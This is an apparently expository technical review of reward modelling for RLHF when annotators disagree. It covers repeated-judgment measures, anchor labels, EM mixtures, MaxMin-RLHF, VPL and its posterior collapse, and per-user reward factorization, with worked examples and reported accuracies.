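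The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. The most common was the amount of detail, which Ana and Ben also disagreed about. It played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and prompts with more than one valid reading to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others, contributed to 14% and 24%.

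They then tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random pair that divided annotators as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. Single-score models, for which a smaller gap between the two rewards was treated as a sign of disagreement, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The 2023 mean-and-variance loss reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. But it predicted individual annotators' choices with only 53% and 57% accuracy, while Bradley–Terry models reached 65% to 68%.

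Zhang and colleagues revised the loss to use ties and the strength of each preference, fit the whole set of labels on a pair, and allow the two scores to be correlated. Together, these changes recovered the lost accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.62 and 0.58. A separate model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings was best at finding disagreement in that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.65. That is better than guessing, but too low for a developer to trust the flag on any single pair.

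### What an even split can mean

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. Their reading of the examples supports this, but the labels alone could not have established it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an even split in anonymous forced choices, however many are collected, is compatible with three different populations: one where everyone chooses at random on each occasion, one divided into two firmly opposed camps, and one where nobody has a preference but the form makes them pick something.

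Their remedy is to collect different data. Code a choice of the long answer as $Y = +1$ and the short one as $Y = -1$, and ask the same people twice. Persistent disagreement is the covariance of a person's two answers:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y]^2$$

Random variation within a person cancels out of the covariance, leaving the variation between people. Asking someone the same question again cannot show whether they lack a preference, so Saravanan and colleagues also let people decline to choose. The share who decline is a second quantity, $\alpha$.

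Suppose half of a population are Anas, who pick the long answer 88% of the time, and half are Bens, who pick it 12% of the time. Each person changes their answer between two askings 21% of the time, so the product of their two answers is +1 in 79% of cases and −1 in 21%, for an average of 0.58. The average answer across the population is 0, so $\tau = 0.58$. Two people drawn at random disagree 50% of the time, 29 percentage points more often than one person gives two different answers. This gap always equals $\tau/2$.

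| Population | Picks the long answer | Switches when asked again | $\tau$ | Declines if allowed ($\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Half Anas, half Bens | 50% | 21% | 0.58 | 0% |
| 29% always want long, 29% always want short, 42% have no preference | 50% | 21% | 0.58 | 42% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Repeating questions can distinguish the Anas and Bens from people choosing at random, but only the option to decline can distinguish them from the population in the third row. Personalization could help the Anas and Bens, but there is nothing to personalize for people choosing at random, so the developer should average out the noise in their answers.

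Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. Their method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tastes, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will make disagreement look more persistent than it is. The method also needs many answers. To guarantee an error below 0.2 with 95% confidence, their bound requires roughly 880 repeated pairs of answers and 3,500 single answers about one comparison. The bound is conservative, since 100 repeats from the Anas and Bens, along with plenty of single answers, would give a typical error of about 0.08. But collecting even 100 repeats for every comparison in a large dataset is unrealistic, so a developer would have to measure $\tau$ on a sample of comparisons.

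The few available repeated judgments suggest that random variation is large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better. Because the questions were personal, nobody else judged the same pairs, so $\tau$ can't be estimated from these figures.

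Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in PRISM who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 57% of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They also note that repeating questions can't detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each answers consistently, $\tau$ will be high, but the remedy may be clearer instructions rather than a personalized model.

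### Why comparisons don't fix the size of the spread

Even when all disagreement is persistent, the data used to fit a normal-curve reward model still cannot show whether a standard deviation of 3 is large. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 10 leaves the fraction inside $\Phi$ unchanged, so the predicted win rates stay the same. They also stay the same if we add a constant to every mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state this as a formal result in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

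Rescaling everything by the same factor would not affect the 2023 results, because it changes neither $r^2$ nor the ranking by quantiles. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the factor can differ between prompts without affecting the fit. Spreads for different prompts therefore can't be compared from the votes alone, and $r^2$, which averages over prompts, depends partly on the scale the network happens to learn for each one. In the extreme case, raters split evenly between two responses, which implies equal means but places no limit on either spread.

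The remedy in Fang and colleagues is to judge some responses individually against two fixed thresholds, $t_1 < t_2$, which amounts to labeling them bad, normal or good. If a share $q_k$ of judgments puts a response above threshold $t_k$, then $q_k = \Phi\big((\mu - t_k)/\sigma\big)$. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, these two equations have one solution:

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma z_1$$

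Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% place it above 0 and 50% still place it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Training adds a loss for these anchor labels to the usual loss for comparisons.

The proof concerns the share of judgments above each threshold. In the experiments, however, the Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 judge gave each response a single score, which was converted into labels using the two thresholds. These labels give the scores a common scale, but they don't show how many people would call a response good. The spread they help to fit may partly measure how hard the labels are to predict from the text.

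Without anchors, the normal-curve model was about as accurate as Bradley–Terry, and its means and spreads were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation. For models trained on MultiPref, they also raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73% to between 78% and 82%. On a second benchmark, however, the model anchored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58%, compared with 59% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. Some of the improvement may come from the outside judges' knowledge, which the models without anchors never received.

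### Newer models

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption about the spread's shape. Its network turns a random number into a score in ten steps, guided by the text of the prompt and response. Repeating this with 32 different starting numbers gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several. The main version learns from ratings. A second version learns from comparisons, which, unlike ratings, have no scale, so it gets one by assigning the winner and loser made-up target scores a fixed distance apart.

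Wang and colleagues compared the main version's output with several people's ratings of the same response in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the output's average distance from the human distribution was 0.80 points on a scale of 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 when the dataset's overall distribution was used as the prediction for every response. The model produced separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses that had both low and high human ratings. But it also did so for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, so separate clusters are weak evidence of a real split among raters.

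The spread was more useful for deciding when to withhold a judgment than for choosing a response. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy rose from 81% to 88% when the model skipped the 30% of cases where its predictions were least certain. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean before choosing the best of several responses improved results by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also found that scoring by lower quantiles led to better responses in best-of-N selection, though they measured quality with another reward model rather than human judges. Neither result approaches the reduction in the 2023 safety test, where the researchers had created a strong conflict that risk-averse scoring could detect.

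A spread attached to each response can show that people disagree about long answers and about formal ones, but not whether the same people like both. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a small set of complete reward functions, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For Ana and Ben's population, a function that rewards length and another that penalizes it would each get about half the weight.

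They prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error allowed, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they add one function at a time, each trained on the remaining error. The theory assumes that every annotator has a fixed ranking, so an even split caused by random choices would also produce opposing functions. Infinitely many sets of functions can also match the same anonymous vote shares. The functions therefore need not correspond to the views of any actual group, and checking whether they do requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

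## Mixtures and latent variables for groups that want different things

A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can try to sort people by taste. The simplest way is a finite mixture, which assumes that every annotator belongs to one of $K$ types. Each type has its own reward $r_k$ and makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the population, but nobody has recorded who belongs to which. If an annotator picked $y_{w,j}$ over $y_{l,j}$ in comparison $j$, the probability of all that person's choices together is

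$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_j,y_{w,j}) - r_k(x_j,y_{l,j})\big)$$

The product inside the sum ties one person's answers to one type.

### Guessing types and refitting rewards

To sort the annotators, the developer needs the rewards, and to fit the rewards, the developer needs the annotators sorted. Expectation-maximization (EM) deals with this by alternating between the two. The E-step takes the current rewards as given and computes the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

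$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

The M-step sets each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators. It then refits each reward to all the comparisons, weighting annotator $i$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{ik}$.

Suppose half the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, and each chooses between a long and a short answer four times. The developer starts with a weak guess that one type's reward is 0.2 higher for long answers and the other's is 0.2 lower. Under this guess, someone who picked the long answer all four times has a 69% chance of belonging to the type that prefers long answers. Refitting the rewards with annotators weighted by these probabilities raises the gap to 0.54, and further rounds raise it to 1.26, 1.88 and 1.99, close to the true value of 2. If both rewards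 start at zero, though, every annotator looks equally likely to be either type and refitting changes nothing. EM therefore needs different starting rewards for the two types, and a bad starting guess can leave it with the wrong groups.

### One policy for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a cruder E-step that assigns each annotator entirely to the type whose reward best explains their choices. They then train a single policy for everyone, aiming to make the worst-off group as well off as possible:

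$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and updates the policy toward that group's reward, regardless of the group's size. Say each user gets 2 points for their preferred length and 0 for the other. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min policy would write long answers half the time, even if users like Ana outnumbered users like Ben three to one. Ben would be better off than under the pooled reward, but he would still get the wrong length half the time.

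In the main experiment, GPT-4 played users from two groups with different tastes. With equal numbers in each group, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority. EM with two reward models sorted all 60 training users into the correct groups by the fourth round.

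The evidence about the final policy is weaker. When GPT-4 compared the max-min policy's answers with the base model's on 50 prompts, the max-min policy won 57.5% of the time by one group's tastes and 60% by the other's. A single-reward policy trained on the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. But Chakraborty and colleagues learned the max-min rewards from evenly divided users, so the fair comparison is with a single-reward policy trained on an even split, which won 56% and 52%. With 50 prompts, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

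Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when the minority is small. They repeated part of the 2024 work, in which most users wanted positive film reviews and the rest wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the max-min policy worked roughly as well for them as for the majority. A small group's reward is fitted only to that group's few comparisons, so a policy that maximizes it may be maximizing mostly error. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead learns a set of features from everyone's data and uses each group's own data only to learn the weights on those features. This raised win rates by up to 20%.

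Comparisons also can't show which group is worst off, because they determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 points to Ben's reward for every response would fit his choices equally well, but Ana would then always have the lowest score, and the max-min policy would produce only long answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data, which rules out max-min.

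### EM without a reward model

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with DPO in a method called EM-DPO, which trains $K$ policies instead of $K$ rewards. The E-step calculates how probable an annotator's choices are under each policy's implied reward. The M-step runs DPO once per policy, with each annotator's comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) describes a related procedure that runs both steps on small random batches to handle large datasets.

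A service that knows a user's type can answer with that type's policy. For users of unknown type, Chidambaram and colleagues train one more policy, which minimizes the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one. Adding 10 points to all of Ben's rewards raises both averages equally, so it no longer affects the result.

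They simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan who each answered 32 opinion questions, with answers distributed as in national surveys. For each country, they scored the learned policy that suited it best. EM-DPO predicted choices with 73.5% average accuracy, against 73.0% for ordinary DPO, and did worse than ordinary DPO for Indonesia and Mexico. Training a separate policy for each country with the true labels reached only 74.0%, so finding the groups could improve accuracy only a little. The shared policy did reduce the largest regret, from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73.

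### When the types can be recovered

If each annotator in the example with Ana and Ben answers only once, a starting gap of 0.2 stays at 0.2 however many rounds of EM the developer runs, and a starting gap of 5 stays at 5. The model predicts that the long answer wins half its comparisons whatever the gap, and that win rate is the only information in the data.

Chidambaram and colleagues give the general version for rewards that are linear in known features. If half the population has tastes $\beta$ and the other half has the opposite tastes $-\beta$, then every comparison splits evenly whatever $\beta$ is:

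$$\tfrac12\sigma(\beta^\top d) + \tfrac12\sigma(-\beta^\top d) = \tfrac12$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two responses' features.

Exact opposites are a special case, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that single anonymous comparisons do determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models over at least five items, except for a set of cases so thin that parameters drawn at random would never land in it. Counting unknowns shows why five is a natural threshold. With $n$ items, each type has $n-1$ free scores and the population share adds one more, for $2n-1$ unknowns, while the data supply $n(n-1)/2$ win rates. Four items give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9. (Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof itself uses algebraic geometry.)

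The theorem is of limited use to a chatbot developer because it assumes exactly two types and exact win rates for every pair of items. Preference datasets usually contain only a few judgments of responses that nobody compares again. A population close to the exceptional cases would presumably also require an enormous sample.

Asking for the best of three responses helps much more. In the earlier example, Ana values the short, long and very long answers at 0, 2 and 4, and Ben values them at 4, 2 and 0. With equal numbers of Anas and Bens, all three pairs split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when they choose among all three answers at once, Ana mostly picks the very long one and Ben the short one, so the long answer gets only 12% of the choices. It would get a third if nobody cared about length, and 24% if their tastes were half as strong.

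Chidambaram and colleagues borrow a general result from econometrics. If infinitely many people each choose once among three responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of tastes. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known features, the responses vary enough, the distribution's tails aren't too heavy, and people's tastes are unrelated to what they are shown. The last assumption fails when users write their own prompts, since someone who likes flowery prose probably asks for more poems.

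They tested this with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one answer per user. EM-DPO predicted the choices of the two opposites with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after training on two-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63% against 65%. Training with the true types reached 76% and 77% for the opposites, so most of the practical problem remained even though the types can be recovered in principle. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way one, which could explain part of the gain.

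The other route is to collect many two-way comparisons from each person. Enough varied comparisons determine a person's tastes without other people's data, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, so a large model needs far more than a user will provide.

### What linked labels buy

Sometimes a developer wants the average reward across users and has no need of the individual types. Shirali and colleagues ask how much annotator information this takes. Their starting point is an approximation to the pooled win rate. Write $\Delta_u$ for user $u$'s reward gap between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap. Then

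$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\operatorname{Var}_u[\Delta_u]$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO in effect keeps only the first term, so when people differ, it misreads the win rate as a statement about the average gap. Correcting for this requires the variance, and they prove that standard estimation methods can't recover the variance from anonymous labels.

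Two labels per annotator are enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary across people. The developer trains a model to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices, then applies it to the same comparison twice. The predicted probability of choosing a given response both times, minus the square of the probability of choosing it once, is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ converts this into a variance of reward gaps. No annotator has to judge the same pair twice, since the model can learn from different pairs. For the Anas and Bens, the calculation gives $(0.395 - 0.25)/0.0625 \approx 2.3$, while the true variance is 4, so the correction is rough when tastes differ strongly. In a small artificial problem with three user types, DPO favored a compromise response, while the corrected version favored the two responses with the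 highest average reward.

With much richer data, an exact method exists. Suppose one member of every type labels each comparison. Shirali and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all of them agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a user picks the first response are $e^{\Delta_u}$, so the odds that a unanimous vote goes to the first response are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

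and the logarithm of these odds is the number of types times the average gap. The Pell Grant example shows how well this works and what it costs. With four types who lose 1 unit from the information and one type who gains 10, unanimous votes favor including it by about 400 to 1, even though most users would rather not see it. But the five agree in only about one comparison in 190.

They prove that, with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly can converge on the right answer only if it ignores every comparison with a disagreement, so it cannot use the other 189. The proof covers losses that depend on the responses only through the policy's and the reference model's probabilities.

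They tested the unanimous-vote loss with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of annotator who preferred different response lengths. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, they built the training data by resampling the simulated votes on each comparison until all three agreed, so the result doesn't account for the data lost by discarding labels. For real data, they suggest fitting a separate reward to each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This uses all the comparisons, but it again requires finding the types.

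### A type that can vary continuously

Most people don't belong to one of $K$ groups. Variational preference learning (VPL) instead represents a user's type as a vector of numbers, $z$, which a neural network estimates from a few of the user's answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

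A language model converts each prompt and response into a vector. An encoder network then combines the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses in each of the user's comparisons, and uses an attention layer to combine the comparisons. It outputs a normal distribution over $z$, $q(z \mid D_u)$, where $D_u$ is the user's set of comparisons. To score a new response, the system draws a $z$ from this distribution, attaches it to the response's vector and passes both to a small network that outputs the reward $r(x,y,z)$.

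Training would ideally maximize the probability of each user's choices averaged over every possible $z$, but that average is too expensive to compute. The method maximizes a quantity that never exceeds the logarithm of that probability, known as the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_u}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

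The first term is the Bradley–Terry fit from before, except that the reward also depends on $z$. The second penalizes the difference between the encoder's estimate for a user and $p(z)$, the standard normal distribution used when nothing is known about the user. If the encoder returns $p(z)$ for everyone, the penalty is zero. Telling Anas from Bens adds a penalty of at least 0.69 per user on average, but it lowers the loss from the first term by about 0.33 per comparison, so the total loss falls once each user has made three comparisons. Developers usually multiply the second term by a small weight.

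The learned rewards have no common scale across users. If the network happens to spread one user's rewards over 100 points and another's over 1, a policy trained to serve both will mostly learn from the first. Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with the average probability that this user would prefer the response to others in the data:

$$\tilde r(a,z) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma(r(a,z)-r(b,z))\big]$$

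The rescaled reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is again the Borda count, so it still depends on which responses are in the data. But it is computed separately for each user, so one person's tastes no longer dilute another's. In simulated tasks where a policy had to steer through a maze to a user's preferred goal, rescaling improved the success rate. The language experiments tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot.

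For those experiments, the researchers built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response on several attributes. One user always chose the more helpful response and another the more honest one. A four-user version added one user who chose by instruction-following and one who chose by truthfulness. The encoder received a few of each user's choices.

| Reward-model accuracy | Two simulated users | Four simulated users |
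|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional reward (mean and variance, or categorical) | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 61.5% |

These figures are for GPT-2. With Llama-2-7B, the two-user result was similar, at 76.4% for VPL and 47.2% for the pooled reward. The pooled scores are low because the researchers removed every comparison on which all users agreed. With two users, that left only comparisons on which they disagreed, so any reward that ignores the user would be right about half the time. The test still shows that a few answers can be enough to tell two consistent users apart. VPL also stayed ahead when a quarter of those answers were flipped, and the spread of $z$ can help choose informative questions for a new user.

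### When the model ignores the type

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reran VPL with newer Llama models and found that its advantage over the pooled reward had almost disappeared. With Llama-3.2-3B, VPL scored 62.4% on two user types and the pooled reward scored 62.3%. On four types, VPL scored 57.0% and the pooled reward 57.1%. The data probably differed from the 2024 version, because a pooled reward should score only about 50% on a test made up entirely of pairs that divide users evenly.

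The cause on four types was posterior collapse, a long-known failure in other models trained with an evidence lower bound. The encoder returns the same distribution for every user and the reward network ignores $z$, so the system becomes an ordinary pooled reward model. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy answers about complicated texts make $z$ unreliable early in training. The reward network can already fit much of the data from the prompt and response alone, so it learns to ignore $z$, and the encoder then gets no training signal to improve.

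They detect collapse in two ways. In the swap test, they exchange the chosen and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons and give the result to the encoder. An encoder that has learned something about taste should encode the swapped comparisons differently. In a run without collapse, the mean of $z$ changed sign and its variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed run neither changed. The other check measures the share of active units, which are the numbers in $z$ whose estimated mean varies noticeably from user to user.

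With four user types, VPL had no active units with either of two Llama models, at any of three weights on the KL term. With two types, it collapsed only at the smallest weight, so too strong a KL penalty can't be the whole explanation. Active units don't guarantee better accuracy either. With two types and the middle weight, about 90% of units were active, yet accuracy was no better than the pooled reward's, because the encoder was distinguishing users in ways that didn't help predict their choices.

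Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) builds the swap test into training. With $\mu$ for the mean of $z$ and $\ell$ for the logarithm of its variance, it adds the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed weight. The loss is zero when swapping a user's choices exactly reverses the direction of the mean and leaves that of the log-variances alone. SPL also passes $z$ through a series of invertible transformations, called a flow, so that its distribution need not be a normal curve. The part of the encoder's output that reverses under swapping shifts $z$, and the part that stays the same stretches it. Finally, $z$ rescales and shifts the response's vector instead of sitting beside it, which lets the network turn the user's influence up or down.

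| Accuracy | Two types, 3B model | Four types, 3B model | Two types, 8B model | Four types, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 62.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 57.0% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 63.3% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

On four types, SPL had 82% active units with the smaller model and 96% with the larger, and added at most about 2% to computing time. The gain was a modest four to five points on four types and about one point on two.

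The swap loss adds little accuracy, even though the method is named after it. On four types with the 8B model, the swap loss alone left accuracy at 57.2%, and removing it from the full method lowered accuracy only from 62.2% to 62.1%. The flow produced most of the gain, with help from either of the other two parts. The rescaling mattered more when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels. With the 3B model, the full method then kept 61.4% accuracy, while a version without rescaling fell to 58.1%.

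The benefit also depends on how many comparisons each user has provided. When the encoder received only two to four per user, SPL scored 58.1% on four types, compared with 56.9% for the pooled reward.

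## Shared reward features with weights for each user

Reward factorization scores a response for user $u$ as $\mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)$ and usually needs no encoder. All users share the neural network that computes the $K$ reward features, and only the $K$ weights $w_{u,1}, \dots, w_{u,K}$ are specific to each user.

Suppose one feature scores detail and the other warmth. Response A scores (2, 0) and response B scores (0, 1). For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), A's reward is 1.6 and B's is 0.2. The gap is 1.4, so under the Bradley–Terry model this user picks A 80% of the time. For a user with weights (0.1, 0.9), A's reward is 0.2 and B's is 0.9, so this user picks A 33% of the time.

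A service that must give both users the same response does best with A, which they prefer 57% of the time on average. If it can give A to the first user and B to the second, the average rises to 74%. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) show in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that choosing the response after learning who the user is never lowers this average.

The idea comes from recommender systems. A service with 1,000 viewers and 10,000 films can't ask every viewer about every film. Collaborative filtering estimates the missing ratings by treating the table of ratings as the product of two much smaller tables, one with a few numbers per viewer and one with a few per film. With five numbers for each viewer and film, that takes 55,000 numbers instead of 10 million. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to comparisons of chatbot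 responses. Prompt-response pairs take the place of films, and there are far too many possible pairs to list, so a network computes each pair's numbers from its text.

### Fitting the features and the weights

The developer fits the features and weights together, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons labeled with anonymous rater IDs. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the $K$ weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so a bad starting guess can't lead to a bad solution, as it can with EM.

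The new user's comparisons have to vary to identify both weights. The choice between A and B depends only on $2w_1 - w_2$, so weights of (1.2, 1.0) predict the same 80% as weights of (0.8, 0.2). A comparison between two equally warm responses that differ in detail would distinguish these two sets of weights.

The features are not unique. Suppose we replace "detail" with "detail plus warmth" and keep "warmth" as it is. A then scores (2, 0) and B scores (1, 1). If the two users' weights become (0.8, −0.6) and (0.1, 0.8), every reward is the same as before. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weights can offset any invertible change of features in this way. The first user's negative weight on "warmth" therefore doesn't mean that this user dislikes warmth.

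Rater IDs appear to matter for learning the features. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given 10 comparisons from each of 500 unseen users, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to the same 10 comparisons did not improve its predictions. The researchers conclude that pooled training doesn't produce features that capture how people differ. Another possible reason is that the last layer has far more than 32 weights to set from 10 examples.

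They also prove a bound on how far a model's average loss in training can be from its average loss on the whole population. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

for $m$ raters who each judge $n$ pairs. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from pair to pair for one rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. If both are 1, 100 raters with 10 comparisons each give 0.105. Raising that to 1,000 comparisons each only brings it down to 0.100, but 1,000 raters with one comparison each give 0.045. This is an argument for recruiting more people. It doesn't mean that one answer per person is enough to learn anyone's weights, which the example of Ana and Ben rules out.

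### What each design stores

LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to 1, so the 80% win rate for A over B is enough to determine both weights in the example. Because weights can't be negative, the model can represent a user who dislikes warmth only if another feature rewards its absence. The restriction also limits how consistent a user's predicted choices can be. Even a user who puts all the weight on detail is predicted to pick A only 88% of the time, unless the network learns larger scores for everyone.

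PReF, a method by Shenfeld and colleagues, leaves the weights unconstrained and focuses on making the fit stable. It arranges the labels in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It gets its starting values from singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by a product of two smaller ones. It then improves the fit to the labels while penalizing large weights. Results varied much more between training runs that started from random values.

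The table is useful only if several users judge the same pairs, which they don't in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the users and add labels until each prompt had 50. To question a new user, PReF picks two responses that differ in the direction where the estimate of the user's weights is least certain. About 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

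Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different picture, in which each user has an ideal point and prefers responses close to it. The ideal point is a mixture of $K$ prototypes $\mathbf{p}_k$ that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\big\|f(x,y) - f(\mathbf{a}_u)\big\|^2, \qquad \mathbf{a}_u = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,\mathbf{p}_k$$

Someone whose ideal lies at 1 on a scale of detail prefers a response at 1 to a response at 0 or 3, whereas a positive weight on detail would always favor the response at 3. Expanding the negative squared distance gives $-\|f(x,y)\|^2 + 2f(\mathbf{a}_u)^{\top}f(x,y)$ plus a term that is the same for every response, so this reward is also a weighted sum of shared features, one of which, $\|f(x,y)\|^2$, has the same weight for everyone. A second version of PAL replaces distance with an inner product, and Bose and colleagues note that this version is a special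 case of their formula.

Personalized RLHF, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, can work without a reward model. It uses a version of DPO to train the language model together with an embedding for each user, a vector that the language model receives as extra input. Each user can have a separate vector, or all the vectors can be mixtures of a few shared ones. Chen and colleagues tested both variants with simulated users, most of whom preferred longer summaries while the rest preferred shorter ones. Both variants correctly predicted 91% of choices for users seen in training, but did no better than ordinary DPO for new users.

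A developer can also give each user a low-rank adapter, which changes the reward model's parameters. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes sharing half of the adapter, so that user $u$'s correction is $BA_u$, with the same $B$ for everyone. For the GPT-3 matrix in the earlier example, this halves how many numbers the developer stores per user, to about 49,000. That is still thousands of times as many as in a list of weights, and the paper's theory implies that each user must provide correspondingly more data. But adapters let people's rewards differ in ways that no fixed set of features captures.

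| Method | Stored for each user | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | $K$ weights that sum to 1 | Unseen PRISM users, about 4 comparisons each | 71.0% accuracy (pooled reward: 61.0%) |
| PReF | $K$ unrestricted weights | 28 volunteers, 15 comparisons each | Preferred to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time |
| PAL | $K$ weights on prototypes | Unseen users who judge summaries by length, 10 comparisons each | 91.6% accuracy (ordinary DPO: 55.4%) |
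| Personalized RLHF | One vector, or weights on shared vectors | The same summaries, unseen users | About 55% accuracy |
| Adapters with a shared half | One small matrix per adapted layer | Five labelers who also supplied training data | 74.7% accuracy (best earlier method: 73.3%) |

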